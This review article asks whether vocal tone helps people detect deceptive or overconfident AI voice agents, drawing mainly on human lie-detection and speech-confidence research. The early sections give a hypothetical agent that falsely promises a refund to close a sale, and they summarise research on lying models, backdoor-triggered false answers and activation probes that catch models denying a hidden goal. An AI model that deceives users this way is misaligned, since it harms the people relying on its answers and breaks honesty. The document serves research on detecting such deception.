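# Whether voice and tone make AI deception harder or easier to detect

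## Deception, tone of voice and how detection is measured

Telephone agents, voice assistants and companion apps now answer people aloud, in voices that can sound sure, hesitant or warm. People take such tones in a human speaker as signs of what the speaker knows and whether they are sincere. The psychology of lie detection, the engineering of synthetic speech, and AI safety research on detecting when models lie all bear on whether this habit helps or misleads people when the speaker is an AI system.

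Suppose a caller who is about to buy a plane ticket asks the airline's voice agent whether she can get her money back, and the agent answers, "Yes, you get a full refund until Friday." In one version of this call, the airline allows refunds and the answer is right. In a second, the airline dropped refunds last month but the language model behind the agent has only the old policy, so the answer is wrong although nothing in the model marks it as wrong. In a third, the text the model is working from includes the current policy, which rules out refunds, but the agent gives the same answer because it was instructed to close the sale. If the model writes the sentence and a separate program reads it aloud, the three recordings can be identical.

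### Lying, being wrong and sounding too sure

Deception is causing a false belief by saying or implying something that the speaker represents as false. The agent that promises a refund despite having the current policy deceives the caller, while the agent with the outdated policy makes an honest error. Everyday usage is looser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the dictionary definition of deceiving covers anyone who passes on a mistake in good faith, and some philosophers accept that result. Many others insist that deceiving has to be intentional. The study of AI systems needs some such restriction, since otherwise every wrong answer that a user believes would count as deception.

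A person can deceive without saying anything false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. A person can also deceive without words, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. So tone of voice can mislead even when the words don't. "That should be fine", said with complete assurance, can leave the caller with a belief that the words alone would not support.

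Overconfidence is a separate fault, in which a speaker expresses more certainty than their chance of being right warrants. The agent with the outdated policy may be overconfident as well as wrong, and a lucky guess in a firm voice is overconfident even though it is right. Calibration is how closely the confidence a speaker expresses matches the share of their answers that are right. An agent that expresses 90% confidence in each of 100 answers is well calibrated at that level if 90 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 are.

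*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, also lists "non-deceptive" and "calibrated" as separate properties. Calibration includes not conveying a belief with more or less confidence than the model has. A model could meet that standard and still be wrong more often than it sounds if its own confidence is too high.

Deception and overconfidence look alike to an observer because both involve stating a false claim firmly. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate how likely each written answer was to be correct (belief) and how firmly the model could defend it if challenged (commitment). The models reported more commitment than belief for deceptive answers, whereas an honest but overconfident model should report high belief too. Readers who did not see the ratings compared pairs of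 deceptive answers, and in 78% of comparisons they said they would rather follow the one with higher commitment. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are only self-reports, and some models with a planted trigger for false answers rated those answers as probably true.

There is less agreement on what it means for a model to represent a claim as false. One approach is to compare the model's answers across situations. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted it as a lie when the model contradicted that belief under pressure, and as an inaccuracy when the belief itself was false. Across 27 models, those with more training compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of .87) and, if anything, less honest (−.60), so accuracy is poor evidence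 that a model will not lie.

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that states only what it believes, an undeluded system as one that believes only what is true, and a truthful system as one that states only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but neither property alone guarantees truthfulness. The agent with the outdated policy is honest but deluded.

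In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something. The context may contain clear evidence for it, as when the agent's instructions state the current refund policy. The model may give one answer under pressure and the opposite answer once a tester removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible. Or the model may have gone through training in which it had to learn the fact to do well.

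Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt that seems to push a model into lying may instead change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false answer is honest. They also count a known falsehood as strategic deception only if it is an attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Their scale of deception comes from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so, an opossum plays dead by reflex when it feels threatened, and a poker player bluffs because of what he thinks his opponent will conclude. A synthetic voice that sounds assured in every sentence is like the stick insect. It may well mislead people, but its tone does not change in response to the claim or the listener.

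Sometimes nobody can tell what, if anything, a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" in such cases. Researchers then can't label a spoken answer as honest or deceptive, so they can't score a lie detector on it, however good the recording is.

### What a voice adds to the words

A paralinguistic cue is anything in the voice beyond the words. Many of these cues belong to prosody, the pattern of pitch, loudness and timing in an utterance. The cues that matter most for judging speakers are familiar from ordinary conversation.

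| Cue | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How high or low the voice sounds | "You're leaving" turns into a question when the last word rises |
| Loudness | How strong the sound is | A student's voice fades towards the end of an answer she is unsure of |
| Speech rate | Words or syllables per second | People slow down to dictate a phone number |
| Response delay | Time between the question and the start of the answer | A friend waits two seconds before saying he likes your haircut |
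| Filled pause | A hesitation sound such as "um" or "uh" | "Her name is, um, Katherine" |
| Voice quality | The texture of the sound: breathy, creaky, tense, hoarse | Someone with a cold sounds hoarse on the phone |

Software can measure several features of the voice directly, including pitch, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in cycles per second (hertz). *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (Spence, Villar and Arciuli, 2012) gives typical averages of 100 to 150 hertz for men and 175 to 250 for women. Speech rate also varies widely between people and between languages. Spence and colleagues therefore compared each speaker's lies with the same speaker's truths, since a pitch of 180 hertz means little without that speaker's usual pitch for comparison.

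Whether a cue helps people detect a lie depends on both its validity and its use. Cue validity is how strongly the cue is linked to lying, or to being wrong. Cue use is how strongly listeners rely on it when they judge. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) examines both with a lens model, named after Egon Brunswik's account of how people judge things they cannot observe directly. The model places the cues between the speaker and the judge.

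Their worked example is a cue in the words: the amount of detail in a story. Lies contain somewhat less detail than truths, with a correlation of −.20 between lying and detail. Judges do suspect stories with little detail, with a correlation of −.37 between detail and the judgement "lie". If detail were the only thing connecting lies to judgements, and the relations were linear, the correlation between actual and suspected lying would be the product of the two:

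(−.20) × (−.37) ≈ .07

A cue's contribution to detection is the product of how closely it is connected with lying and how much listeners rely on it. Perfect detection would be 1. The product is zero if nobody listens for the cue or if the cue has no connection with lying.

A vocal cue can also indicate the opposite of what people believe. *Pauses in Deceptive Speech* (2006) found that pauses were more common in truthful speech than in deceptive speech in the interviews it analyzed. A listener who took every "um" in those interviews as a sign of lying would have done worse than one who ignored them. The pattern for filled pauses may differ in other recordings, but this result shows why a popular belief about a cue isn't evidence that the cue is valid.

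Listeners may also confuse a speaker's certainty with honesty. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, define certainty as how much speakers believe the information they have, and honesty as whether they pass on what they believe. The listeners in their experiments relied on nearly the same pattern of pitch, loudness and duration to judge both. The airline's caller may therefore mistake an agent's unsure tone for dishonesty, or a confident tone for honesty.

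### Scoring a judge of lies

The percentage of statements that a lie detector, human or mechanical, classifies correctly depends on both its ability to tell lies from truths and its general readiness to believe. A judge who answers "true" to everything detects no lies, but scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, and 95% when one statement in twenty is a lie.

Most people have a truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of experiments and found that people judged about 56% of statements true. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, which gives the average accuracy of 54% usually quoted in the literature. Much of the gap between the two rates comes from truth bias.

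Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a judge separates lies from truths, apart from any leaning towards calling statements true or false. In the usual model, each statement gives the judge an impression of honesty that can be expressed as a number. Lies produce a bell curve of impressions, and truths produce another with the same spread, centred somewhat higher. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′. The judge sets a threshold and calls everything above it true. A trusting judge sets a lower threshold than a suspicious one, but moving the threshold does not move the curves, so d′ stays the same.

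To calculate d′, let Φ be the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point, and let z be its inverse. Then

d′ = z(share of truths judged true) − z(share of lies judged true)

Bond and DePaulo found that people judged, on average, 61% of truths and 53% of lies to be true, so d′ is about 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20. When Bond and DePaulo computed d′ separately for each group of judges, the mean was 0.24.

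With equal numbers of lies and truths, a judge does best with the threshold halfway between the two centres, at a distance of d′/2 from each. This is also the unbiased position, because the judge then makes the two kinds of mistake equally often. The share of each curve on the correct side of the threshold is the accuracy:

best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

With equal numbers of truths and lies and the threshold midway between their curves, accuracy is Φ(0.1), or 54%, for d′ = 0.2, Φ(0.295), or 62%, for d′ = 0.59, and Φ(1), or 84%, for d′ = 2. Accuracy also depends on where the judge sets the threshold. If a judge with a d′ of 2 lowers it to the centre of the lie curve, she accepts 98% of truths but catches only half of the lies, and her accuracy drops to 74%.

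### Who could do the detecting

An ordinary listener has the words, the sound of the voice, what she already knows about airlines, and usually only one call to judge from. Software that analyzes the audio can measure pitch and timing far more finely and compare thousands of calls. But if the outdated agent and the lying agent produce identical recordings, the d′ between them from the audio is zero, and neither the caller nor any program can tell them apart by voice.

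A developer who can also see inside the model can read the policy text in its context, ask again without the sales instruction, and examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether activations could reveal lying in two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, only one of which was telling the truth. They left out the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the honest ones. That is a d′ of about 3.4 on the scale above, compared with 0.2 for people judging people. However, the denials were text, and the researchers knew from the models' training which one was lying, which a developer facing a deployed voice agent often would not know.

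## How lying changes a human voice and how well listeners hear it

People may score so low at detecting other people's lies because lying hardly changes how a person talks, or because listeners pay attention to the wrong changes. Much of the research on this began from the expectation that liars give themselves away. According to Bond and DePaulo, a pioneering 1969 article by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen opened with Freud's remark that betrayal oozes out of a person "at every pore". Ekman and Friesen used the term "leakage" for signs of a hidden feeling that escape the liar's control.

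### Why lying might change the voice

*Unobtrusive Deception Detection* outlines a 1981 theory with four causes of leakage: arousal, negative feelings, mental effort and attempts at control. Negative feelings and arousal affect the voice together, because a liar who fears being caught becomes aroused, which raises pitch and loudness.

Suppose a traveller carrying three undeclared watches tells a customs officer that she has nothing to declare. If she fears a search, her muscles tense, including those that stretch her vocal folds, and she pushes air through the folds harder. Tighter folds vibrate faster, as a tightened guitar string does, so her pitch rises. The stronger airflow makes her voice louder.

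She also has to invent an answer that fits what the officer can already see, and avoid revealing the true one. If this takes more thought than telling the truth, she should take longer to start, pause more, speak more slowly and make more slips. But Bond and DePaulo point out that some everyday lies follow a script and take less effort than a scrupulously accurate answer. Saying "I'm fine, thanks" is easier than explaining exactly what is wrong.

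Liars may know that hesitation looks suspicious and try to sound fluent. People who rehearse an answer and monitor their own delivery should say "um" less and respond sooner, and perhaps sound flat or over-prepared. These efforts could explain why the speakers in *Pauses in Deceptive Speech* paused less often when they lied.

Effort and control therefore have opposite effects on hesitation. If people hesitate equally often on average when lying and telling the truth, it could be that lying has no effect on hesitation, or that it makes some liars hesitate more and others less. In either case, hesitation doesn't help a listener detect lies if she doesn't know which kind of liar she is hearing.

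Honest people can show the same signs. A traveller with nothing to hide may still fear that the officer won't believe her, and may have to think hard to remember what she bought. Bond and DePaulo argue that when being believed matters a great deal, truthful speakers also resemble the popular picture of a tormented liar.

### How much the voice changes

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues. For each cue, it calculated d, the average for lies minus the average for truths, divided by the standard deviation. The two bell curves now describe the speaker's behaviour instead of a judge's impressions, but d works like d′, so Φ(d/2) is again the best possible score, here using only that cue.

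| Vocal cue | Difference between lies and truths (d) | Best possible score from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal tension | 0.26 | 55% |
| Pitch | 0.21 | 54% |
| Speaking rate | 0.07 | 51% |
| Response delay | 0.02 | 50% |
| Filled pauses | 0.00 | 50% |

Only vocal tension (how tense a voice sounds) and pitch differed reliably between lies and truths. If the standard deviation of pitch across a group's statements were 20 hertz, a d of 0.21 would mean that lies were about 4 hertz higher than truths, which is far less than the normal difference between two people of the same sex. Delays and filled pauses, the measures that correspond most directly to mental effort, did not differ on average.

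Pitch rose more when speakers had an incentive to be believed. DePaulo and colleagues found a pitch difference of 0.59 in studies with an incentive and practically none in studies without one. The arousal account predicts this pattern. A judge who used pitch perfectly could reach 62% accuracy on speakers with an incentive. However, according to Hartwig and Bond, all the pitch studies together, with and without incentives, had only 294 speakers in 12 samples.

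Small samples can make a cue look stronger than it is. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates have greatly inflated many of the effects in this literature. The pitch samples averaged about 25 speakers. If 25 people each lie once and tell the truth once, their average change in pitch must be at least about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes to be significant on a conventional test. If journals prefer significant results, a small real effect is published mostly when chance has enlarged it, and a review that pools the published studies overstates the effect too. The true rise in pitch may well be below 0.21.

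Reviewers disagree about whether liars take longer to answer. Sporer and Schwandt (2006), in *Paraverbal Indicators of Deception*, pooled studies of nine speech behaviours and found that liars spoke at a slightly higher pitch and took slightly longer to answer. Preparation may account for some of the disagreement, since someone with an answer ready doesn't have to think one up on the spot. Bond and DePaulo found 15 studies that varied preparation time. Judges told lies from truths somewhat better when speakers had not prepared, and they judged prepared messages to be more truthful.

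Overall impressions of a speaker distinguish lies from truth better than counts of single features. In Hartwig and Bond's figures, lying correlates .14 with sounding uncertain and −.30 with sounding direct, compared with .01 for silent pauses and .03 for filled ones. So liars sound slightly less committed to what they say. But an impression of directness can come from wording as much as from tone, and these correlations don't separate the two.

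### How well listeners tell lies from truths

Bond and DePaulo's average of 54% correct comes from 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 people judged 16 messages of about 52 seconds each, and in most experiments half of the messages were lies. The averages for different groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one in seven exceeded 60%. A good part of that range is due to chance, and after Bond and DePaulo allowed for it, the standard deviation between studies was only about 4.5 percentage points. People who assess credibility for a living did no better than anyone else.

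Some judges only saw the speaker, some only heard the speaker, and most did both.

| What judges had | Correct judgements | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Audio only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

People who could hear the speaker were better at telling lies from truths than people who watched silent video, whose accuracy was close to chance. But a recording includes the words as well as the tone, so the advantage may have come from the words. In experiments that compared the media directly, people who read transcripts also did better than people who watched silent video, and Bond and DePaulo found no reliable difference in accuracy between transcripts and audio. Relatively few experiments used transcripts, though (only ten comparisons set them against silent video), so they could have missed a small benefit from hearing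 the voice.

The high share of audio statements judged true in the last column of the table may come from the kinds of lies and speakers that researchers happened to study with audio, rather than from people being more believable when others hear but don't see them. The share was even higher, at 63.4% against 56.2% for video with sound, after Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies, such as the speakers' motivation and preparation. But when the same experiment used both audio and video, they found no reliable difference in how truthful the messages seemed. They also found none between audio and transcripts.

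Bond and DePaulo suggest that people picture a liar mostly in visual terms, as someone who fidgets and looks away. When speakers had an incentive to be believed, the share judged truthful on silent video fell from 54.4% to 46.8%. The incentive had no significant effect on how truthful they sounded. Nerves apparently make people look dishonest without making them sound dishonest, even though the studies of pitch suggest that motivated liars' voices rise in pitch.

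Some prior exposure to a speaker helps people judge whether that speaker is lying. In 21 experimental comparisons, judges with prior exposure averaged 55.9% correct, and judges without it averaged 52.3%. Hearing the speaker's ordinary voice may have given judges a baseline, but most of them could also learn how the speaker normally looked and chose words.

Bond and DePaulo also report an accuracy d of about 0.40. This is the gap between how truthful truths and lies seem to judges, divided by a standard deviation that mostly reflects differences among the judges, so it does not measure sensitivity. Suppose judges accept 58% of truths and 50% of lies, a gap of 8 points. If the judges' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, d is 0.4. If the standard deviation is 8 points, d is 1.0, although the judges are right no more often. Putting 0.40 into Φ(d/2) would give an accuracy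 of 58%, which is too high. The mean d′ of 0.24 gives 55%, close to the actual results.

More recent evidence is no more encouraging. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, filmed 14 people who each described one real misfortune and one invented one, such as an accident or a crime. They gave 246 participants eight of these statements each, as audio, transcript or video with sound. They expected those who watched the video to do worst because the picture would distract them.

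| What participants had | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| Transcript | 58.8% | 39.5% |
| Video with sound | 58.2% | 36.6% |

The medium made no significant difference. Listeners accepted 60.7% of the truths and 60.7% of the lies, which is a d′ of zero. On a ten-point credibility scale, they rated the truths 5.9 on average and the lies 6.0. The speakers had little to lose, so arousal may not have affected their voices much. Participants had also just answered questions about verbal signs of lying, which may have drawn their attention to the words. Still, if mental effort alone clearly changed the voice, the change should have been audible in people making up an accident for a minute and a half.

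### Wrong cues or weak cues

People's accounts of how they spot liars suggest that they use the wrong cues. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey in which the most common belief in 51 of 58 countries was that liars avoid your gaze. They doubted that people know how they make these judgements, so they looked for behaviour that went with being called a liar in 153 samples of speakers. Eye contact had only a weak correlation with the judgement "lie" (−.15, where 0 would mean no connection). Judges were much more inclined to suspect people who seemed incompetent, ambivalent or uncertain.

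The cues that lead people to judge someone a liar overlap considerably with the cues that accompany lying. Hartwig and Bond compared 57 cues and found that the more strongly a cue was connected with lying, the more strongly it tended to be connected with being judged a liar (a correlation of .59). In 25 samples where researchers had measured both connections in the same speakers, the correlation was .72. But the cues were on average nearly three times as strongly connected with judgements as with lying itself, so people read far too much into them.

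To find out what limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond extended the single-cue calculation to several cues at once:

accuracy = how well cues predict lying × how well cues predict judgements × how well the two predictions match

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

Each number is a correlation. The .36 measures how well a statistical formula using two or more cues predicts whether someone is lying. The .63 measures how well a similar formula predicts whom judges will suspect, and it is lower when judges apply their cues inconsistently. The .93 is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it measures how close judges come to weighting the cues correctly.

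The scarcity of good cues limits judges' accuracy more than their choice of cues does. If judges gave every cue exactly the right weight, accuracy would rise from .21 to .23, and if they also applied the cues with complete consistency, it would reach .36. Hartwig and Bond compare lie detection with 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, in which cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of .80. If lying were that predictable, the same imperfect judges would reach .47.

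The .93 is less certain than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers by assuming that whatever the cues fail to explain about lying is unrelated to whatever they fail to explain about judgements. When they replaced this assumption with typical values from other fields, the match came out between .73 and .86. Even then, the main limit on accuracy would be how poorly the cues predict lying. The figures cover gestures and wording as well as the voice, and the results for individual vocal cues look less favourable to listeners.

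| Vocal cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Sounding uncertain | .14 | .43 |
| Silent pauses | .01 | .27 |
| Filled pauses | .03 | .22 |
| Response delay | −.02 | .18 |
| Speech rate | .07 | −.21 |
| Pitch | .14 | .07 |

Listeners suspect people who hesitate, answer late or talk slowly, though none of these habits has a detectable connection with lying. They seem to take little notice of pitch, which does have a detectable connection. By the single-cue calculation, sounding uncertain would contribute .14 × .43 = .06 to accuracy and silent pauses only .003. Listening for pauses can lead people to suspect honest speakers who hesitate, perhaps because they are unsure, and listeners already tend to hear uncertainty as dishonesty.

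It is hard to say whether listeners neglect pitch. The 95% confidence interval for the .07 estimate runs from −.16 to .29, and an earlier review of 13 studies found that high pitch was among the strongest reasons for suspicion, with a correlation of .32. Hartwig and Bond also found no case in which judges mistook a reliable sign of honesty for a sign of lying. Even listeners who relied on pitch alone and used it perfectly would reach an accuracy of only .14.

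### Why listeners believe most of what they hear

In most of these experiments, half the statements are lies, unlike in ordinary conversation. The communication researcher Timothy Levine built his truth-default theory around that difference. He argues that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a fact that contradicts the story. Since most people are honest most of the time, this default is usually right and saves a great deal of checking.

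Levine's model of accuracy makes the effect of the mix of lies and truths explicit:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Bond and DePaulo found that judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. At those rates, judges would score 54% on an even mix, about 60% if one statement in twenty were a lie, and 48% if nineteen in twenty were, even though their ability to tell truths from lies would be the same. Equally perceptive staff could therefore have quite different success rates on a customer service line where nearly every caller is honest and on a hotline that fraudsters have taken over.

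Levine also proposes that average accuracy is 54% rather than 50% because a few people are transparent liars, who give themselves away to almost anyone, while most people give no useful cues. If one lie in six is transparent and judges guess about everything else, they will catch 58% of the lies and recognise 50% of the truths, which averages 54%. On this account, the small average differences in pitch and tension could reflect large changes in a few speakers, whose lies listeners would detect easily, and no useful change in the rest.

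*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory. It examines the veracity effect, which is people's higher accuracy on truths than on lies, along with truth bias and the consequences of testing people on equal numbers of truths and lies. The data alone cannot show that people believe others by default, because participants in lie-detection experiments know that some of the statements are false, and that kind of prompt is supposed to switch the default off.

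Other researchers explain truth bias differently. The four experiments in *The Source of the Truth Bias* tested whether people believe speakers as a mental shortcut and correct themselves when they think harder. In some conditions participants became less inclined to answer "true", but the decline did not depend on how much time they had to think or on the medium. The last experiment supported another explanation, that people accept a statement when it seems consistent with itself. If so, belief comes at least partly from evaluating the statement. Bond and DePaulo propose a social reason, that calling a statement a lie means accusing someone of being a liar, which is serious. Any of these could produce the 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies, so accuracy figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

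The accounts differ more on the effects of suspicion. In most experiments, suspicious judges catch more lies but reject more truths, so their overall accuracy stays roughly the same. Bond and DePaulo found the same trade-off between studies, with groups that caught more lies recognising fewer truths (a correlation of −.53). Critics of truth-default theory have reported that distrust can push accuracy below chance because people rely more on false cues. Its defenders reply that these cues are uninformative, so relying on them should leave accuracy at chance. Neither side has found that telling people to be suspicious makes them good at detecting lies.

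### Which causes need a body or a fear of being caught

People overestimate how much their lies show, so the fear of detection that supposedly gives liars away is partly unfounded. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students each recorded one true and one false video about news events and were offered payment for convincing viewers. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers were not much better than chance at telling them apart.

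Arousal can reveal a lie through the voice only if the speaker fears the consequences of being caught or feels guilty, and has muscles and breathing that respond. The evidence on pitch fits this, since liars' pitch rose when they had an incentive and barely rose without one.

Mental effort can change a liar's voice only if the speaker composes the lie while talking and has limited attention to divide between the two tasks. The speaker doesn't need to feel fear or have vocal folds. The change should fade if the speaker prepares the lie beforehand, and disappear if somebody else wrote it. Deliberate control requires a speaker who can adjust the delivery and has some idea of which tones people trust, but it doesn't strictly require a body.

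A press secretary who reads out a false statement she believes has no fear of being caught lying and no story to invent, so her voice carries none of the strain the writer may have felt. The same is true of a program that reads finished text aloud, and the program also has no muscles to tense. Of the causes of vocal change in liars, only effort and control could have a counterpart in a machine, and in people the measured effects of effort on the voice are close to zero.

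## What a human voice reveals about certainty

Tone is a better guide to whether a speaker knows something than to whether the speaker is honest. A friend who is asked for the capital of Australia sounds like they know the answer if they say "Canberra" with a falling pitch, but sounds like they are guessing if they pause and say it with a rising pitch. Psychologists call a person's own sense of knowing an answer the "feeling of knowing", and Brennan and Williams (1995) called a listener's impression of it the "feeling of another's knowing".

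Research broadly agrees on what confident speech sounds like. In *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, Goupil and Aucouturier (2021) summarise it as louder than doubtful speech, with a falling pitch, and note that listeners can use both cues to tell how sure a speaker is. Jiang and Pell (2017), in *The Sound of Confidence and Doubt*, also found that confident speech was faster. But their speakers were actors, who may exaggerate when trying to sound confident or add other traits such as dominance.

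In recordings of real answers, it is hard to tell why a speaker sounds certain. A driver who got a clear look at a number plate is more likely both to be right about it and to feel sure. Her firm voice could come from the clear view, from being right or from feeling sure.

### Being sure and being right

Goupil and Aucouturier separated these possibilities by recording 40 people alone, with no listener to impress. In each trial, a made-up word such as "bazin" appeared on a screen for 16 milliseconds. After a delay of 16 to 116 milliseconds, a string of symbols covered it. Shorter delays made the word harder to see. The screen then showed two similar words, such as "bazin" and "bizan", and participants said aloud which one had appeared. They then rated how well they had seen the word and, from 1 to 4, how sure they were of their answer.

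This gave 9,033 usable answers. Goupil and Aucouturier measured the length of each spoken word and tracked its pitch and loudness across 20 equal slices. Sure answers are more often right, so comparing sure with unsure answers could not show whether confidence or accuracy affected the voice. The researchers therefore used statistical models to estimate the effects of confidence, accuracy and the delay, each with the other two held constant.

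People said correct answers more loudly than incorrect ones, and how sure they felt made no further detectable difference to loudness. They took longer to say words they were sure of. Average pitch did not differ between sure and unsure answers, but the way pitch changed over the word did. Early in the word, pitch was higher when the speaker was right and when the speaker felt sure. Over roughly the last quarter of the word, pitch depended only on confidence, falling when people felt sure and rising when they did not.

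This order makes sense if people evaluate an answer only after they have found it, and are still evaluating it when they start to speak. Goupil and Aucouturier point to a similar order in brain recordings, where signs of perceiving and deciding appear several hundred milliseconds before signs of self-evaluation.

The voice also carried some information about accuracy that the speakers did not have. Whether people felt sure or unsure of an answer, the early part of the word was higher in pitch when the answer was right. To test how well a machine could use this information, Goupil and Aucouturier used a simple program that classifies a new answer by the majority label among the most similar answers in a labelled set. They gave the program equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, so it could not succeed just by detecting how sure the speaker was.

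| Speaker's confidence rating | Program's score at telling right answers from wrong |
|---|---|
| 4 (fully confident) | 60.2% |
| 3 | 54.6% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 53.2% |
| All answers | 54.5% |

Guessing would score about 50%, and only the results for ratings of 3 and 4 were reliably better than that. If these scores are treated as ordinary accuracy, 60.2% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 and 54.5% to about 0.2, which is close to people's sensitivity to lies. The program did best with fully confident speakers, and listeners most need help with them because their words give no warning when they are wrong. But the program's measurements were adjusted for each speaker's usual voice, and someone listening to a stranger on the telephone has no such baseline.

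Intonation also changed more with confidence and accuracy in speakers who were good at the task than in those who were bad at it. Tone may therefore be least informative in speakers who know little, although they are the ones a listener most needs to identify.

### Answers from memory

In everyday life, people answer from memory more often than they recognise a word that has just flashed on a screen. In *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026) had 40 students at the University of Groningen learn the English translations of 35 Lithuanian words. The students saw a Lithuanian word, said the translation aloud and moved a slider to show how certain they were.

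The 5,186 answers showed much the same division. Loudness correlated .12 with being right and .06 with feeling sure. A rising pitch towards the end of the word correlated −.12 with feeling sure and only −.04 with being right. Of the three models Wilschut and colleagues compared, the one that best fit the data tied loudness to the strength of the memory, and pitch and speed to confidence. Wilschut reports the same split in *The Sound of Recall*, a conference summary covering two experiments and more than 10,000 spoken answers.

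All these correlations are small. The students' own confidence ratings correlated at .39 with being right, so asking students how sure they were was far more informative than measuring any one feature of their voices. Voice measurements can still add information over many answers. An earlier Groningen study, *Improving Adaptive Learning Models Using Prosodic Speech Features*, recorded over 7,000 utterances from 44 people learning vocabulary. According to Wilschut and colleagues, the voice helped predict which words learners would remember later, even when the model already included the speed and accuracy of their answers.

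Wilschut and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into pronouncing an answer they can barely retrieve, so they say it more quietly, and that they judge the answer afterwards and express that judgement through pitch. They acknowledge a simpler explanation for the timing. English words tend to be stressed, and so loudest, before the final syllable, while the pitch movements that mark the end of an utterance come last.

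In *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025), participants studied a set of faces and, tens of minutes later, picked out the ones they had seen by saying "Number One", "Number Two" and so on. These phrases have nothing to do with the faces, so differences in how people said them could not come from the content of the memory. People started correct answers sooner and said them faster, louder and at a higher pitch than incorrect ones. Speech rate and starting time predicted accuracy even after controlling for explicit confidence ratings. Pitch and loudness added no predictive value beyond those two measures.

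Eyewitness testimony is closer to ordinary conversation. Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, analyzed 3,344 statements by 51 Swedish speakers who had just watched a film of a staged crime. About 77% of the statements were correct. The witnesses were trying to tell the truth, so their errors were honest mistakes. Results across the four experiments were consistent for loudness but not for speed.

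| What people said | Loudness of correct answers | Speed of correct answers | Pitch of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word just seen on a screen | Louder | No difference after allowing for confidence | Higher early in the word |
| The translation of a Lithuanian word | Louder | Slower | Higher early in the word |
| The number of a familiar face | Louder | Faster | Higher |
| A detail of a filmed crime | Louder | Faster, with shorter pauses | No meaningful difference |

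Wilschut and colleagues think answer length may explain the disagreement about speed. A student who says only "bread" has less room to hesitate between words than a witness describing a getaway car. But "Number Three" is short too, and people said it faster when they were right. Until someone explains the difference, listeners need to know how people usually talk during the same task before they can treat fast speech as a sign of knowledge.

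Loudness is a more consistent cue, but it is hard to use. A loud answer may come from a speaker who remembers well, one who always talks loudly or one who is holding the phone close. As Wilschut and colleagues point out, listeners who hear a single word have nothing to compare its loudness with. A fall in pitch is easier to hear because it happens within the word.

### How much of this listeners hear

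Gustafsson and colleagues played the witnesses' statements to 277 people in Sweden, the United States and India. Each person heard 100 statements, about half of them correct, and judged whether each was right and how confident the witness sounded. The researchers asked listeners to pay attention to the tone of voice and told them that the witnesses were sincere. None of the American or Indian participants understood Swedish.

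On average, listeners accepted 65% of the correct statements and 59% of the incorrect ones, with a mean d′ of 0.19, slightly below people's average for detecting lies. The Swedes did not do significantly better than the others. The Americans and Indians could judge only by sound, and their d′ scores of 0.15 and 0.21 were both reliably above zero, so the voice itself helped them very slightly.

Listeners also based their impressions of confidence on better cues than people usually use to suspect a lie. Longer pauses correlated at −.20 with the witnesses' own confidence and −.22 with how confident they sounded to listeners. For loudness, the correlations were .20 and .30. A pause is therefore a weak but valid sign of doubt, but it has practically no validity as a sign of lying.

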